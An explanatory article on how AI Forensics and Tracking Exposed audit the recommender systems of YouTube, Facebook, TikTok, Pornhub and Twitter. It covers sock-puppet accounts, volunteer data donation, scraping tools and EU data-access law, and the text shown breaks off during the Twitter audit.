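# How AI Forensics and Tracking Exposed audit algorithms: sock puppets, data donation and open-source tools

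## The two organisations and the idea of an adversarial audit

From 2016 to 2023, the European collective Tracking Exposed studied how Facebook, YouTube, Amazon, Pornhub and TikTok choose what to show their users. Its successor, the non-profit AI Forensics, continues this work and now also examines chatbots. Both have worked mostly without the companies' cooperation. Their researchers run automated test accounts, ask volunteers to install browser extensions that record what appears on their screens, and write programs called scrapers that copy content from a service's pages.

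Most of the systems they study are recommender systems, software that chooses and orders the content a platform shows to each user, such as the suggestions beside a YouTube video. In March 2020 volunteers for Tracking Exposed opened the same BBC video about the symptoms of coronavirus, and YouTube suggested different videos to different people. Some suggestions appeared only to volunteers with an English-language browser. The whole experiment used five BBC videos in five languages, and Sanna, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *YTTREX*, found that 57% of the recommended videos appeared only once.

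A volunteer who wanted to know why would have found little published explanation. YouTube has described the general structure of its recommender, but not which facts about a person shape that person's list. Publishing the code might not help much. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) give the example of Reddit, which published part of its ranking code. Expert programmers disagreed sharply about what that part did. A ranking program's output depends on its input data, which on a large platform includes personal data about each user. The people arguing over Reddit's code ended up feeding data into it and watching what came out. An outside audit does much the same with a system whose code is secret.

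### From Tracking Exposed to AI Forensics

Claudio Agosti, a privacy activist, started Tracking Exposed in 2016 with help from Italian hacktivists. The group first studied Facebook, starting with political subjects such as the French election of 2017 and the Italian election of 2018. Most members were volunteers then. Agosti (2023), in *Tracking Exposed Evolution*, recalls that the research was limited by how many people would install the extension and how many fake accounts the group could manage.

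A European Research Council grant in 2018 expanded the work. Agosti had become a research associate in Stefania Milan's group at the University of Amsterdam, and he and the postdoctoral researcher Davide Beraldo developed a method that others could repeat more easily. Their project, Algorithms Exposed (ALEX), aimed to turn the activists' tools into software for researchers. By Agosti's count, the collective trained around 250 people in its methods from 2019 on.

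Two years of legal action against platforms were inconclusive, partly because a platform would change its behaviour before the group had finished documenting a violation. Publicity worked better. Major newspapers covered the group's 2022 reports on TikTok in Russia, which also prompted a letter from six US senators.

Agosti, Marc Faddoul and Salvatore Romano founded AI Forensics in 2021. Faddoul had studied YouTube's recommender at the University of California, Berkeley, and Romano was Tracking Exposed's head of research. The two organisations overlapped until Tracking Exposed closed in 2023. Agosti says it closed because the collective had taken on too much: research, lawsuits, tools, training and even a replacement for YouTube's recommendations. AI Forensics continued the audits but not the litigation.

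It was also early to audit chatbots, examining Microsoft's Copilot in 2023 with AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog organisation. In the interview *We can have retaliation against us*, Faddoul told Ströbele Romero that chatbots are becoming "the new gatekeepers of online content". The interview followed the group's investigation of sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot on X.

### Kinds of audit

The word "audit" here comes more from social science than from accounting. In the 1970s economists at the US housing department developed field experiments to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Later researchers sent employers pairs of equivalent résumés, one with a name that suggested a white applicant and the other with a name that suggested a black applicant, and compared the replies. Sandvig and colleagues proposed similar tests of online platforms and described five designs: the code audit,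 the noninvasive user audit, the scraping audit, the sock-puppet audit and the crowdsourced audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) adapted their scheme for regulators and made the API audit a separate, sixth type. An API is an official interface through which a platform supplies data to other software.

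| Audit | What the auditors do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | They read the program, or a plain-language description of it. | Code reveals intentions better than effects, and few engineers understand all of a large platform's code. |
| User survey | They ask users what they have experienced. | Memory is unreliable, and answers rarely establish a cause. |
| API audit | They request data through the platform's official interface. | The interface may not supply the data they need. |
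| Scraping audit | They write a program that copies content from the platform's pages. | A small change of layout can break the program. |
| Sock-puppet audit | They program accounts or browser profiles to imitate users, and record what the platform shows them. | An imitation is at best a proxy for a real user. |
| Crowdsourced audit | They have real users collect what the platform shows them, by hand or with a browser extension. | Each platform needs its own collection tool. |

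Data donation, in which volunteers deliberately share records of what a platform showed them, spans two of the 2014 designs. It is a noninvasive user audit when volunteers browse as usual and a crowdsourced audit when they follow a script, as in the BBC experiment. This affects what auditors can prove with the data, because a script at least holds the starting video constant.

An audit is adversarial when outsiders collect the evidence without the operator's cooperation. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) contrasts this with an internal audit, in which independent auditors work with the developers and receive data from them. Eticas, which conducts both kinds, says its adversarial auditors can start only once a system is in use and do not aim for a complete or conclusive assessment. They look for instances of harm and give regulators better questions to ask.

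### The argument for collecting evidence at the screen

AI Forensics' first argument for working this way is that platforms decide what official data exists and can withdraw it. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how Twitter, now X, ended free API access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle the following year. Tracking Exposed said it avoided YouTube's API from the start because the company could block or limit it.

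The second premise is that official data can differ from what users see, which the collective had measured itself. On the day of the BBC experiment, Sanna and colleagues asked YouTube's API for videos related to each of the five BBC videos. They made one request per language and received fifty videos each time. They compared these lists with the suggestions that the browser extension had recorded on volunteers' screens. For volunteers who had logged in to a Google account, the API lists contained only 11% of the recommended videos. No volunteer received the same recommendations as the API.

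Some of that gap follows from the design. The API does not use a person's history, and a single list of fifty could hardly match suggestions that varied so much between volunteers. But the API lists also lacked some of the videos that YouTube suggested to the most volunteers, which personalisation does not easily explain. The result dates from 2020 and comes from a sample of 68 people, but it is enough to show that researchers could not use that API as a stand-in for users' recommendations, as several published studies had done. It gives no reason to think that YouTube falsified anything.

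Anyone who makes a claim about what users see should therefore collect evidence where they see it. AI Forensics' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) adds that official APIs leave out the data needed to study how recommendations behave. Agosti argues that scholars who rely on company data tend to study how people interact with content, and so end up studying people rather than platforms.

The conclusion is sound for that kind of question but weaker for others, because auditors cannot tell from a screen which posts users reported, what instructions moderators received or which version of a feature the company was testing that week.

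AI Forensics makes a stronger claim, that adversarial methods "guarantee the integrity of our data". This is fair in a narrow sense, because when researchers record the screen themselves, the platform cannot remove awkward rows from the dataset before handing it over. But the platform still decides what appears on the screen, and a sock-puppet audit works only as long as the platform treats the puppet like any other user.

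An independent record can still be incomplete. Sanna and colleagues analysed the first twenty suggestions in each session, but a viewer who scrolls down may load eighty or more. AI Forensics' infrastructure relied for years on the web versions of platforms that most people use on their phones. The group added native support for mobile devices in 2023 because the apps often behave differently.

Independence also does not ensure a representative sample, meaning one in which the people or accounts studied closely match the population in question. The 68 volunteers had answered a call on Tracking Exposed's website. Sanna and colleagues declined to generalise from them and could not answer the question that had prompted the experiment, which was whether YouTube curates its English recommendations more carefully than those in other languages. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, treats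 independence, access and method as separate conditions of a strong audit, which seems the better approach.

### Official access under the Digital Services Act

The main alternative in Europe is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that obliges the largest platforms to assess systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to minors, and to give researchers data. These obligations apply to services that reach about 45 million people a month in the EU, a tenth of the population. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of covered services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Before the law, researchers depended on the data platforms chose to share.

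Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. Under paragraph 12, they ask a platform directly for data that is already public. *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40 of the Digital Services*, guidance from the Romanian regulator ANCOM, confirms that people at non-profits may apply. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data that scrapers can't collect, such as internal user profiles, moderation records and perhaps the results of the platform's own experiments.

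That second route has demanding conditions, which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science research institute, set out in a keynote reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (Bruns, 2026). Applicants must work at an academic institution, though not necessarily in the EU, and be free of commercial interests. They must study a systemic risk, need data that is not publicly available, meet formal information-security standards and file a separate application for each platform. The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, decides on the application. For most platforms that country is Ireland. By Weller's account, a non-profit like AI Forensics could not use this route by itself.

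*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first requests, which Goanta and Iamnitchi made with a colleague for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026. It failed on five of seven counts, including proof that the applicants were researchers. Their university posts should have made this easy to prove, but they had sent documents in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame their own preparation more than the regulator. They say they wrote something like a grant application, when the law called for a legal filing backed by a whole university.

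Others have made little more progress. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026. In mid-September, Weller said that regulators had approved none.

How easily researchers can get public data varies by company. AlgorithmWatch wanted to detect "nudify" tools, which produce sexual images of people without their consent. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that Apple and Google made data from their app stores fairly easy to obtain, while Meta attached burdensome rules. X refused in June 2025, saying the project had not shown a link to systemic risk. Its refusal included a sentence that other rejected applicants had also received. At the end of 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included denying researchers access to public data.

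In late 2026, official data access supplements adversarial collection, but most of the promised access to non-public data is not yet available. Weller recommends combining official access with scraping and data donation. That access would quickly become more valuable if approvals began, because researchers could use it to explain patterns that outsiders can only observe.

### Legal risk and the objections to scraping

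Outside auditors take a personal risk that an applicant under Article 40 mostly avoids. AI Forensics gave the Commission evidence for its case against X. According to Faddoul, the Commission had to share the file with X, and the US Department of Justice then requested it from the company. He says the department leaked the file after the fine, with the group's names unredacted. These claims rest on his account alone. He told Ströbele Romero that the group had no say in this and that the Commission offers no help if someone sues or harasses the group's staff.

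American law has worried auditors for longer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act criminalises unauthorised access to a computer, and in 2014 one of Sandvig's co-authors received legal advice that scraping almost certainly broke it. In 2022 Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, still listed the act, along with contract and copyright law, among the reasons researchers hold back from legitimate audits.

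The platforms also have arguments against such audits. Their terms of service commonly forbid automated downloading, even of public pages, and they work hard to keep out malicious bots, which a researcher's program can resemble. Fake accounts also put false data into the system. On privacy, companies argued during the debate over Article 40 that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data.

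That answer shows that the companies are inconsistent, but it does little to address the concerns of someone whose posts end up in a research database without their knowledge. A better reply is that auditors can limit what they collect. The YouTube extension required no email address or Google profile, and its developers avoided storing unique trackers that could identify a volunteer. A record of which videos YouTube suggested is far less intrusive than a copy of people's posts. Sandvig and colleagues add an ethical test from older audit studies, which also deceived their subjects and did not get their consent. Under that test, the research question must be important enough to justify the deception and lack of consent.

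Faddoul proposes a legal safe harbour for public-interest research, with institutional support when foreign actors attack researchers. Consumer Reports also wants targeted changes to the law for good-faith research. Deciding who qualifies would be difficult. A vetting procedure as demanding as the one Goanta and Iamnitchi could not get through would exclude small organisations, while a loose one would protect commercial scrapers that platforms have good reason to block.

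## Sock-puppet audits: automated accounts that imitate users

Sock puppets let auditors control almost everything a platform learns about a user, so they can run experiments. The researchers create matching profiles and change only one thing about some of them, such as their location, the accounts they follow or the videos they watch. They run all the profiles at the same time, because the content on a platform changes from day to day, and record what each one receives.

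A difference between two feeds proves little by itself, because identical puppets also see different videos. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two new accounts with US addresses side by side, each for four sessions of 250 videos. They compared pairs of videos using the Jaccard index, which is the number of hashtags the two videos share divided by the number of different hashtags across both. The index averaged 10% when the videos came from different accounts and about 20% when they came from the same account. Auditors therefore need to compare two identical puppets as well as two that differ. If d(A, B) measures how much feeds A and B differ, the effect of moving an American puppet to France is roughly d(French, American) − d(American, American).

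In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) test whether the news sites people visit affect what YouTube recommends. Google has trackers on a large share of websites, so it can often observe those visits. Each puppet starts with an empty browser profile and watches one sports video, because YouTube's homepage recommends nothing until a visitor has watched something. The researchers record the homepage as a baseline and divide the puppets into six groups. Four groups read news from outlets of the extreme left, left, right or extreme right, a fifth reads articles that the fact-checkers at PolitiFact have labelled as misinformation, and a control group reads nothing. Once a day for five days, each puppet in the reading groups opens 20 articles, accepts the cookie banners, scrolls for up to a minute on each page and returns to YouTube.

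The whole experiment runs in both Chrome, which lets the trackers work, and Brave, which blocks them. If tracking shifts the recommendations, the shift should appear only in Chrome. The first results, from 100 puppets, fit that pattern. The recommended videos moved slightly closer in meaning to PolitiFact's list of false claims in Chrome, by 0.0134 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but not in Brave. This evidence is weak so far because Chouaki and colleagues give no margin of error and no separate figure for the control group, and because a video that debunks a false claim would also score as similar to it.

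### Guardoni

Tracking Exposed automated its own puppets with a program called Guardoni. The researcher writes a list of web addresses and viewing times, and Guardoni opens a browser and works through the list. Tracking Exposed's *How to install automation scripts* gives an example with three YouTube videos. The browser waits two seconds for each page to load, then starts the video. It plays the first video to the end, the second for 165 seconds and the third for 15.

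According to Tracking Exposed's *Guardoni documentation*, Guardoni relies on the collective's browser extensions to record data. It loads them when it starts, and they copy what the platform shows into a database. Researchers can therefore collect data from puppets and volunteers in the same format. They can also share a list so that a colleague's puppets get exactly the same viewing history.

A fixed list cannot change in response to what the platform recommends, so Guardoni suits tests that hold a history constant better than tests of where the recommendations lead. Guardoni also needed supervision, because YouTube sometimes interrupted a session with a prompt to log in or try the paid service, which someone had to dismiss. The documentation still described the software as an alpha version that might crash or lose data.

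### Facebook before the 2018 Italian election

The collective's best-documented puppet experiment began on 10 January 2018, eight weeks before Italy's parliamentary election. Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues (2018), in *Biases in the Facebook News Feed*, asked Italian voters to choose thirty public Facebook pages, six for each of five political orientations: left, centre-left, right, far right and the Five Star Movement. They then created six accounts that had no friends, followed all thirty pages and were intended to differ only in their likes. Five of the accounts each "liked" the six pages of one orientation, and the sixth, the undecided one, liked none.

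An extension scrolled each account's news feed every hour from 7 am to 7 pm and saved the posts. That schedule should have produced 728 snapshots per account by 6 March. Computer failures and pop-ups that needed a human response cut the number to between 504 and 674, as Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues report in *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines* (2018), a longer version of the study. They compared accounts using averages per snapshot so that the gaps would not distort the results.

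To find out what Facebook had left out, they needed a list of everything the thirty pages had published, and they got it from Facebook's own API. Their measure of bias compares the two datasets. For the top position in the feed it is

bias = (page's share of the posts that reached the account) − (page's share of all posts published).

A page that wrote 10% of all the posts but 25% of the posts the account received would have a bias of +0.15. With no filtering, every page would have a bias of zero.

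The scores were far from zero. The newspaper *Il Giornale* received much less space than expected from its output on all six accounts, while *La Repubblica* received much more on the far-right and Five Star accounts. Pages that the centre-left account liked filled more than 70% of the top positions in its feed. On the far-right account, however, centre-left posts were the most common. Far-right posts made up about a quarter of that feed, more than on any other account. In July 2018 Hargreaves and colleagues concluded that Facebook tends to reinforce the orientation users express through their likes. The longer version, from September, lists the milder finding that likes affect the filtering, which fits the far-right account's results better.

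The undecided account also received a surplus of Five Star Movement posts. The party went on to win the most votes, and a ranking that favours popular posts could produce that surplus without any political aim.

The study used only one account per orientation, so it had no identically set-up accounts to compare. Hargreaves and colleagues estimated their margins of error by resampling the posts they had collected. Resampling shows how much the results depend on the particular posts, but not how much a second far-right account would have differed from the first. The evidence for a departure from the publication record is therefore strong, but the evidence for differences between orientations is much weaker. The researchers planned to add accounts with similar profiles in later work.

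### TikTok in Russia, 2022

On 4 March 2022, eight days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Russia made spreading "fake" news about its army punishable by up to 15 years in prison. TikTok announced on 6 March that it had suspended new uploads in Russia. Tracking Exposed was setting up automated browsers to compare what TikTok showed in Russia and Ukraine, and those with Russian internet addresses started to fail.

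*TikTok content restriction in Russia* (Romano, Faddoul and colleagues, 2022) reports that on 7 March a search for "ukraine" from a Russian address returned nothing. The next day searches worked again, but only Russian accounts had any videos. The pages of the BBC, the World Health Organization and TikTok itself were empty, and McDonald's had videos on its Russian page but not on its international one. The researchers used home internet addresses as well as VPNs (services that route traffic through another location), which makes it less likely that TikTok was merely reacting to VPN traffic.

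The empty pages pointed to TikTok as the source of the restriction. When a Russian internet provider blocks a site, the browser cannot reach the site's servers. Here, TikTok's servers sent a short description of the account without the videos. An internet provider can cut an encrypted connection, but it cannot remove only the videos from a page. Engineers call a restriction like TikTok's an application-layer restriction, as opposed to one at the transport layer.

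*TikTok's Black Box Obscures Its Role in Russia's War* (Simonite, 2022) reported that TikTok at first declined to comment on the findings. In April, TikTok acknowledged to *The Washington Post* that it had blocked all foreign content in Russia since 6 March, including old videos, and said it had done so to protect its users and employees from the new law. Tracking Exposed's *TikTok content restrictions in Russia* (2022) quotes that acknowledgement. Outside auditors seldom get such confirmation from the company they study.

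The investigation's best-known figure has a weaker basis. Tracking Exposed's *TikTok blocks 95% of content for users in Russia* reported that 55 million people had lost 95% of the content previously available to them. Romano and colleagues estimated this figure from audience share, without counting videos. They reasoned that users in Russia made up about 5% of TikTok's audience, so 95% of the content must have come from abroad. This assumes that each country's share of videos equals its share of users. If users in Russia had posted twice as many videos per person as everyone else, the loss would have been about 90%.

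The estimate also measures the catalogue, not viewing time. Someone who mostly watched Russian-language videos may have lost only a small part of what they would otherwise have seen, and the systematic observation began too late to record a normal prewar Russian feed. *The Impact of TikTok Policies on Information Flows During Times of War* (Romano, Kerby and colleagues, 2023) later presents the 95% reduction as an outcome of the test, without the original caveat.

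A second report, Tracking Exposed's *Pro-war content dominates on TikTok in Russia* (April 2022), relied mostly on scraping and covered the upload ban. The researchers repeatedly tried to upload videos over twenty days and found that the ban did not fully work until 25 March. They also collected around 1,000 of the most viewed videos for each of twelve war-related hashtags. The report estimates that pro-war videos rose from 58% of war-related posts before the announcement to 93.5% after it, and attributes this to the badly enforced ban. The threat of prison could also explain the rise, since it would have silenced opponents of the war even if TikTok had not restricted uploads.

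#### "Shadow-promotion"

A TikTok report of 30 June said that videos from accounts outside Russia were not available in Russia. In July Tracking Exposed tested this with a puppet that had a Russian address. The puppet opened the profile of Sputnikvideo, a Russian state outlet, and saw no recent videos. After it followed the account, a Sputnikvideo clip from 17 May appeared in its For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos, although TikTok had supposedly stopped new uploads in March. Tracking Exposed published the result in August in *Shadow-promotion* (2022). It coined the term "shadow-promotion" for the algorithmic promotion of content that a platform is supposed to have banned.

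The researchers repeated the procedure with the BBC and the football club Dynamo Kyiv, to cover foreign news and a non-political account. Seitz reports in *‘A way to quietly get around the ban it implemented’* that the puppet received a BBC video about the invasion within minutes of following the account. A few verified accounts seemed to escape the ban entirely, and Romano told Euronews that the group had found six or seven (*TikTok is still promoting banned Russian content to users says report*, 2022).

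TikTok had said the foreign videos were unavailable, and a single one in the feed is enough to contradict that. Calling this "promotion" is a stronger claim. The puppet had requested the account's videos by following it, and the test did not measure how many Russians received such videos without doing so. The test also can't show whether TikTok delivered the videos deliberately or by mistake. TikTok may have applied the ban to profile pages and forgotten the recommender, or, as the researchers suggested, it may have wanted to look obedient while keeping its Russian audience interested. Euronews and Seitz both asked the company, but neither article includes a reply.

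AI Forensics used a similar location test during Poland's 2025 presidential election. TikTok adds labels to election videos to direct viewers to official information. The researchers used one non-personalised account and a VPN to view the same videos from Poland and from six countries with large Polish communities, including Germany and the United States. *Tiktok's Polish Elections Labels* (2025) reports that the labels appeared only in Poland, so Poles abroad did not see them.

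In the same investigation, researchers found 23 videos alleging election fraud, with more than 4.5 million views in total. Nearly 80% of them had no label even in Poland. That percentage does not describe election videos in general, because the researchers found the 23 by searching the posts of seven accounts already spreading such allegations. The location result is more reliable because only the viewer's apparent country changed.

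### Puppets and real viewers

The Russian puppets hardly needed to behave like real people, because the ban was supposed to apply to everyone in the country. Realism matters much more for claims about how a recommender affects its users, such as the claim that YouTube leads them towards extreme politics. In several earlier audits, bots that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with politically biased videos. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) object that this does not show what the recommender caused, because a real viewer might have chosen equally or more biased videos without it.

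They tested this with viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen had tracked. They selected 125 histories, 93 of them from viewers who watched mostly far-right news. Such viewers made up only about 1% of all the histories, so a random sample would have contained very few.

For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The second always played YouTube's top suggestion, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, then subtracted each recommendation-following bot's score from the score of the bot that copied the person.

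On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The gap was small for viewers of centrist news and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

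This is good evidence that YouTube did not push passive viewers to the far right in early 2023, when the bots ran. It is weaker evidence about active viewers. The people in the panel had been using YouTube with its recommendations switched on, so their recorded preferences may partly reflect earlier suggestions. A partisan viewer may also pick the one partisan video from a sidebar of thirty, which a bot choosing at random would rarely do. Hosseinmardi and colleagues add that their bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days and that the viewing histories exclude mobile phones.

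Few auditors can buy a panel like Nielsen's. The Kempelen Institute (KInIT) in Bratislava, where Mosnar and colleagues work, has instead built puppets that choose their actions with a language model, as its *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) describes. Software transcribes a video's soundtrack, and the model labels the topic and, for political subjects, the stance. If the labels match the puppet's assigned interest, the puppet watches the whole video, likes it and bookmarks it. Otherwise it skips to the next one. The best model identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time on 350 videos that people had labelled.

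The institute used such puppets to compare TikTok accounts registered as minors with adult accounts that had the same interests. TikTok did not appear to target formal advertisements at minors based on their interests, which EU law forbids. But it did closely match influencers' promotional videos to those interests, especially unlabelled ones. Unlike a Guardoni list, these puppets respond to what they see, but a real teenager's interests are much less tidy.

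### Repeating an audit three years later

Mosnar and colleagues set out to repeat two earlier audits of TikTok, mainly one that Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman published in 2022. The work took five months and about nine person-months. The published code for that study lacked essential parts, including the description of its database, and the link to the other study's code did not work. The papers omitted details such as how long the puppets should watch a video. In some of the original tests, the puppets spent less time on the videos they were supposed to like than on the others.

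TikTok's pages also had a new structure, which changed again during the work and differed between countries, so the researchers had to rewrite the software that read them. Livestreams now made up about one item in 20 and advertisements about one in four. TikTok banned five puppets during the audit and another 15 afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers gave up. They suspect that some of the rented addresses were not in the countries the seller had advertised.

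The new audit ran in January and February 2025. Earlier studies had found that following an account influenced the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos did. In the earlier studies, watching more than 75% of a video added little effect, whereas playing it four times had a strong effect in the new audit. The measured effect of moving a puppet to another country depended on how similarity was defined. By the strict Jaccard index, the move reduced the similarity of the puppet's feed roughly tenfold. By a looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared one hashtag, similarity fell only from 80–90% to about 65%.

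The researchers ran some of the tests twice within a short period and got matching results, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. But they could not tell how much of it came from changes at TikTok and how much from flaws in the old designs. They published their code and data to make the next comparison easier. No later team can repeat a test of an event like the Russian restrictions, which changed from one day to the next. Tracking Exposed kept the responses from TikTok's servers as evidence and published the April dataset with the code that produced its graph.

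As a final check, Mosnar and colleagues used the EU's data protection law to request TikTok's records on their puppets. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The same happened to ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. This problem may affect many other audits. In this one, watching may therefore have seemed more powerful than following partly because TikTok had ignored the follows. Anyone who now repeated the 2022 shadow-promotion test through the website could find nothing for the same reason, and would have to check TikTok's records before concluding that the ban worked.

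## Data donation: recording what real users are shown

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives real users the right to a copy of their data, the same right that Mosnar and colleagues used to check TikTok's records on their puppets. Some users give that copy to researchers. Others install a browser extension that saves pages as the platform displays them. Both are forms of data donation, but researchers use them to answer different questions.

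The data file that users can download from a platform mostly describes what they did there. In *Investigating Usage of TikTok for Information and Advice-Seeking*, Ur, Bryson and Jennings ask people to download their TikTok data and share their watch history, search history and advertising interests. AlgorithmWatch made this easier with DataSkop, an app that requests the file from TikTok on the user's behalf. The file can cover activity from before the study began, and it includes viewing on a phone.

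A list of watched YouTube videos leaves out the suggestions the person ignored. If the list contains three conspiracy videos, an auditor cannot tell whether YouTube offered little else or the viewer picked them from a page of thirty suggestions. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), a news app's audit of its own recommender, separates what users prefer, what the app shows them and what they read. The gap between what people are shown and what they watch is smaller on TikTok, where the feed plays one video at a time.

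A browser extension records suggestions in order, whether or not the volunteer clicks on them. But it collects data only after the volunteer installs it, and it usually doesn't capture what they see on their phone. It also can't show whether the volunteer looked at an item, only that the item loaded on the page.

### One record, from screen to server

Tracking Exposed's YouTube extension did nothing until the volunteer opened its menu and switched it on, according to the group's *How and why data is processed*. Small grey logos then appeared in the corner of YouTube's pages. The extension also generated a pair of cryptographic keys, one to sign each record and the other to let the server check the signature.

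When a volunteer opens a YouTube video, the Tracking Exposed extension waits until YouTube has sent its suggestions. It then copies the page's HTML, the code from which the browser draws the page, and sends the signed copy to a server in Germany. The server checks the signature and stores the HTML with the video's address and the exact time. A sample record in Tracking Exposed's documentation, for a concert video by the Italian rapper Salmo, gives the time as 22:46 on 1 August 2019.

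Next, a program called a parser extracts each suggested video's position in the list, title, channel and length, and whether YouTube had marked it "recommended for you". It files the record under a pseudonym made of three random foods, here caramel-macaroon-succotash. The server keeps the HTML, so researchers can go back for details the parser missed, but they also hold more information than they need.

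Volunteers could view, download or delete their records on a personal page, or give someone else access to some of them. The server identified each volunteer only by a public key, which worked as a password despite its name. Volunteers who lost their key could not recover it by email.

### Why a history without a name is still personal

A pseudonym offers limited protection. Someone may know a few videos that a person watched and roughly when, perhaps because the person posted links to them. They could look for the one history that contains all of those videos and then read the rest. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* explains that the news app's researchers withheld their raw logs because of this risk.

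A history can also reveal intimate facts about an unidentified person. Maris, Libert and Henrichsen (2019) point out in *Tracking sex* that outside companies may infer visitors' sexual interests from the addresses of the porn pages they open.

Tracking Exposed therefore treated both the pseudonym and the sequence of videos as personal data under the GDPR. Volunteers had to opt in and could withdraw. The server kept records for six months by default, but volunteers could choose any period from two weeks to a year. Only the volunteer could see their own full sequence. Outside researchers who received part of the data had to agree not to publish unredacted records and to delete their copies when the project ended. The collective also planned to announce any data breach through the extension, since it had no other way to reach its anonymous contributors.

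The collective later promised TikTok users stronger anonymity. Tracking Exposed's *Data donation for activists and researcher* (2022) describes the data as "100% anonymized" and says that even the collective cannot link one donor's records to each other. If that was literally true, nobody could have followed a donor's feed over time or found all of that donor's records to delete them. The YouTube policy is more credible because it states that the link exists and limits its use.

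Newer tools give volunteers more control by keeping data on their own computers. Zeeschuimer, a Firefox extension from the University of Amsterdam, reads the data that platforms send to the browser and stores it there until the user exports it. *Zeeschuimer*, a 2025 review by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, reports that the extension misses TikTok livestreams and the sponsored and suggested posts in Instagram's main feed. The Instagram gap is serious for an audit because the platform chose those posts for users who did not ask to follow them.

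### The Pornhub experiment

In January 2020 Tracking Exposed asked strangers to watch Pornhub following a script. The idea of studying the site came from Giulia Corona, a student in Milan who wanted to write a thesis on its algorithm. Agosti recalls a European politician asking why anyone would investigate Pornhub when people might like its personalisation. Agosti's answer is that the site has an unexamined influence on people's sexuality.

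The volunteers installed an extension and visited six pages in order:

1. the homepage
2. the page of personal recommendations
3. a video that had been on the site for 11 years
4. the recommendations again
5. a video from the day before
6. the homepage again

The researchers expected everyone to get the same eight related videos beside the old video and a changing set beside the new one.

More than 100 people took part over 24 hours, and Tracking Exposed kept 87 complete sequences. As predicted, the old video brought up the same eight suggestions for everyone, while those for the new one fell into eight groups by topic, which changed with the time of day. One volunteer completed the script twice, just after midnight and at 3 pm, and got a different group each time. The volunteer's country cannot explain the change, although the first session might have influenced the second. The homepage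 and the recommendations hardly changed between visits, perhaps because two videos were too few to affect them.

The test used only one old video and one new one, so it could not show that age caused the difference. The collective reported "many little insights and nothing groundbreaking".

The design lies between ordinary donation and a sock-puppet audit. The volunteers used their own devices, in different countries and with their own histories, a variety that is hard to imitate with puppets. But they watched what the script specified, so the results do not describe ordinary use of Pornhub. The auditors controlled only the steps, so two volunteers who got different suggestions could also differ in location, browser, history and time of visit.

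A script also protects privacy to some extent, because everyone watches the same videos. Tracking Exposed released the data under new pseudonyms, although its rules allowed such releases only for profiles that researchers controlled. Some risk remained, because a volunteer's homepage could reflect what that person had watched before the test.

#### What the published paper found

In *The platformization of gender and sexual identities* (*Porn Studies*, 2022), Rama, Bainotti and colleagues considered the volunteers' data unsuitable for substantive conclusions and used it only for background. To study personalisation more closely, they returned to sock puppets. They created ten accounts, one for each gender identity on Pornhub's sign-up form, and set all ten to be interested in women. In February 2021 they used the accounts to automatically save 490 copies of the homepage, each with 51 videos.

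Three of the five homepage sections showed every account the same videos. In the "Recommended for You" section, the accounts for a man, a woman, a mixed couple, a male couple and "other" received much the same videos. The accounts for a trans woman, a trans man, a non-binary person and a female couple received different videos, and their homepages lacked the section with a recommended category. Rama and colleagues conclude that Pornhub reinforces a heteronormative view, which treats heterosexuality and conventional gender roles as the norm.

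The missing section is good evidence that declared gender alone changed the page. The differences between individual identities are less certain because each had only one account, the same weakness as in the 2018 Facebook experiment. The researchers repeated the collection a month later, but Pornhub had changed its homepage, so they left the second dataset out. Every account was interested in women, so the recommendations are also weak evidence of what gay men see. The sign-up form sends gay men to a separate section of the site.

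### A crowdsourced audit of Twitter

Auditors learn more from donated records when they can compare them with what the platform could have shown. Paul Bouchaud, who now works at AI Forensics, and two colleagues used this comparison to audit Twitter. In autumn 2022 they recruited volunteers through newspapers, radio and advertisements on Twitter, and offered each a report on the political diversity of their feed. A browser extension called Horus recorded the feeds on desktop computers while people browsed as usual. The main analysis covered 463 people who were active in March and early April 2023.

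The team then used Twitter's API to find out what the accounts these people followed had published. For any group of posts, they calculated

amplification = (share of the group's posts that appeared in the feed ÷ share of all posts by followed accounts that appeared) − 1.

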